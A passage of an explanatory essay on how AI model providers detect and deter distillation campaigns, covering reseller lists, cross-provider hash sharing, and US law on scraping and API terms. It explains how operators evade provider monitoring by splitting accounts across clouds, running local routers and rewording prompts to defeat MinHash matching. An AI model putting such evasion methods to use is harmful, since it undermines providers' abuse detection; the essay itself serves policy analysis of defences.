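That year, the Interactive Advertising Bureau's technical group introduced a remedy called ads.txt, a text file in which a website publishes a list of everyone allowed to sell its ad space. Each line gives an exchange, the seller's account number there, and whether the seller is the site itself or a reseller. Before bidding, the buyer's software looks up the account number in the file. If it isn't there, the buyer should refuse the offer.

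Bashir, Arshad and colleagues followed the standard for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019). Among the 100,000 most popular sites, more than 60% of the publishers they studied had adopted it, and most exchanges appeared to respect it. But the researchers also saw major exchanges buy unauthorised space, and many ads.txt files contained errors.

Fraudsters learned to work through the listed sellers. In 2020 Integral Ad Science described 404bot, an operation that offered ad space on pages that didn't exist. It exploited publishers' long, unreviewed lists of resellers and cost advertisers at least $15 million, by the firm's estimate. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2024), by Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, found misinformation sites sharing seller accounts with unrelated publishers, which made it hard for advertisers to tell which site they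 were paying.

A list of authorised API resellers would protect honest buyers, some of whom now pay for Gemini and get a weaker model. It would do much less against transfer stations. Advertisers check ads.txt to avoid losing money, but a transfer station's customers usually know that the access is unauthorised and buy it because it is cheap or because they can't get it otherwise.

The list would be more useful to the provider. OpenAI already requires advance approval for services that connect third parties directly to its models. If an unapproved account is plainly serving hundreds of unrelated people, OpenAI can close it for reselling without proving that anyone is training a model. For approved resellers, the provider could borrow another advertising standard, in which each offer carries a record of every intermediary that handled it. A reseller would label each customer's requests with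 a stable code that doesn't name the customer. A dishonest reseller could give one laboratory many codes, so the provider would still need to audit the reseller's records.

### A campaign in fragments

An operator can send requests for the same OpenAI model through OpenAI's API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's. In the earlier example of 400 accounts that each sent slightly more than usual, the group as a whole was 4 standard deviations above normal. If the operator splits the accounts evenly among three companies, each company sees a group only 2.3 standard deviations above normal. A deviation that large occurs by chance about once in 100 trials, which is too often to justify closing the accounts.

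Routing services such as OpenRouter split the traffic further, but they can identify which customer sent each request. According to CNAS, OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose makers permit distillation. The customer has to switch it on, so it won't stop anyone who intends to break the rules. Operators can also run free routing software such as LiteLLM on their own computers, in which case no outside company holds records linking the requests to one customer.

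Cloud companies' privacy promises are a harder obstacle, since many customers chose a cloud because of them. The cloud company could run the developer's detector on its own computers and investigate the alerts itself, so that customers' text would never reach the developer. But the promises may also restrict how the cloud company uses the text, and CNAS notes that the company's security, abuse and sales teams may each hold different parts of the evidence.

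CNAS proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts and other signals. It bases the proposal on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos so that each can find copies on its own service. If two companies had matching prompt hashes, they would know they might be seeing the same campaign, and neither would have to show the other its prompts.

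Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, so companies would need a method that tolerates small changes, such as MinHash. Each company splits a prompt into overlapping five-word sequences, applies the same 100 hash functions to all of them, and keeps the lowest result from each function. The fraction of these 100 numbers that match between two prompts estimates their Jaccard similarity, the measure SynchroTrap uses to compare accounts. Two prompts that combine the 150-word template from the earlier example with different 50-word questions have 146 of their 246 distinct sequences in common, so about 59 of the 100 numbers should match. Unrelated prompts should have almost no matches.

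The method would also match many innocent prompts, because popular coding tools send the same instructions to every provider. It fails if the operator has a model reword the template. Hashing also doesn't fully hide the prompts, since anyone who can guess one can compute its hashes and check whether they are in the database.

### What the law lets companies share

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and doesn't involve prices. Congress passed a related exemption in 2015. CNAS argues that extraction doesn't fit these rules neatly, because it involves misuse of a service that customers pay for rather than malware or a break-in. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue new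 guidance.

The concern is reasonable. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that many fraudulent accounts use cards from a certain issuer, that resembles ordinary threat sharing. But an agreement among the largest developers to refuse the same customers, some of whom are building competing models, could look like a boycott. The developers would be safer sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself, as banks formally do with MATCH.

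The other doubt concerns the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what communications providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled how that exception applies to sharing across the industry. The law restricts the disclosure of content more than that of other records, which a provider may give to anyone except a government body. Sharing a payment detail with another company is therefore easier to defend than sharing a prompt. It is less clear whether a hashed prompt counts as content, or what a company may volunteer to the government.

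Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, nevertheless signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats to their models. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information about security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect extraction.

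The Forum had six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include the three largest American cloud companies, but not xAI or OpenRouter. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law let them share, and that guidance on extraction would be especially valuable (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). None of these sources reports how many campaigns the companies found by sharing, so their results can't be compared with those of card networks.

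The White House promised in April to share information with developers and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought this would make some difference but wouldn't stop the campaigns, and compared it to the ineffective measures the US had used against Chinese intellectual property theft for 20 years. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI at least named companies and described their methods. Intelligence agencies can sometimes identify who is behind an account, which a provider may never learn from its own logs.

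### Scrapers in court

American courts have been reluctant to treat copying from public web pages as hacking. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 2019 and again in 2022 that hiQ probably hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because no one needed permission to see the pages.

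But hiQ eventually lost. It had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, which forbade scraping, and its contractors had used fake accounts to view profiles while logged in. In November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached the contract, and the case ended the next month with a judgment that required hiQ to pay $500,000 and banned it from further scraping.

Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and proxy access, did better against two other social networks. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't forbid copying public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out, and that Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. In May another judge in the same district dismissed X's complaint. X's users own the copyright in their posts, so the judge wouldn't let X use contract and other state-law claims to create its own copyright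 system for those posts.

Website owners have since turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. According to Sookman (2025), a New York judge ruled in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, doesn't violate this ban.

Reddit and Google both sued SerpApi under the DMCA for selling automated access to Google's search results, which include extracts from Reddit posts. Google protects the results with SearchGuard, a system of browser checks and CAPTCHAs. Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity, a SerpApi customer. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) describes a test post that only Google's crawler could find, and whose contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. A model provider can get the same kind of evidence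 by sending a random string through a reseller.

On 31 July 2026, the New York court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that SerpApi argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents. He dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they amounted to complaints about copying, which copyright law governs. At this stage a court assumes the complaint is true, so he hasn't decided whether SerpApi or Perplexity broke the law.

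Google has done worse so far, although SearchGuard is its own system. The DMCA protects an access control only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority, and Google doesn't own most of what its results display. A California judge dismissed Google's complaint on 20 July because it included no licence terms showing such authority, according to Search Engine Journal. She also permanently rejected claims about results that contained no copyrighted material. Google added licence terms in August, but the judge dismissed the amended complaint in November, according to Schwartz (2026), *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. She gave Google until 30 November to try again and didn't rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

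The DMCA would probably help a model provider even less, because its ban on bypassing access controls covers only copyrighted works. American copyright requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model may not qualify.

### What a customer agrees to

A contract claim is stronger for a model API than for a public website. People can read a public page without accepting any terms, and Meta lost because its terms didn't cover logged-out visitors. An API customer accepts the terms when opening the account, and each request carries a key that ties it to that account. A hacking claim is also more plausible than it was against hiQ if the customer gave a false name or came back after a ban, because the provider had restricted access and the customer got in by deception.

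The provider's claim should be strongest when it concerns something other than copying, such as a false identity or the sale of access. After the X and Reddit rulings, a defendant could argue that a ban on reusing answers is another attempt to create a private copyright. A laboratory that buys stored conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct extraction.

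Even a strong claim achieves little if the defendant is beyond the reach of US courts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. CNAS reports that the defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. An American court can order American companies to hand over records or disable a domain, but collecting damages from a Chinese laboratory with no US assets would be very difficult. According to Just Security, criminal charges against people in China would likely face the same problem.

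Just Security favours sanctions, starting with the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. But according to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't treat answers from a model API as a controlled export, so a provider might still be allowed to serve a listed company. Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. China has threatened countermeasures, and Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals China's most serious option.

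### The case for open access

SerpApi pointed out in its defence that Google built its search engine by copying other people's websites, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. Masnick (2026) objects that suits like Google's and Reddit's put toll booths on the open web that are aimed at AI companies but shut out everyone else. Journalists and researchers also scrape websites, often to check things the owners don't want checked. The appeals court in the hiQ case worried that companies could create information monopolies if they alone decided who may collect publicly visible data that they don't own.

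Scraping imposes costs on websites. Google estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of automated searches a day. But a website can recover these costs by charging for heavy use, or reduce them by limiting it, without claiming control over what people do with public information.

AI developers are in an awkward position when they object to extraction, because they trained their own models on scraped text. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract and trespass, among other claims. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the charge of hypocrisy needs an answer. One answer is that crawling a public page differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names. That difference supports action against the false accounts, but OpenAI's terms also forbid honest, paying customers to train competing models on answers they bought, and it does much less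 to justify that.

Sharing makes this distinction more important. A start-up that one provider bans for building a competing product can still buy from another, unless the first provider has reported it as an extractor. Academics who send thousands of similar prompts to test a model's safety could also be reported and lose access to every model they study. A shared warning should therefore include the evidence and an expiry date. When a provider reverses a ban on appeal, it should have to tell every company that received the warning.
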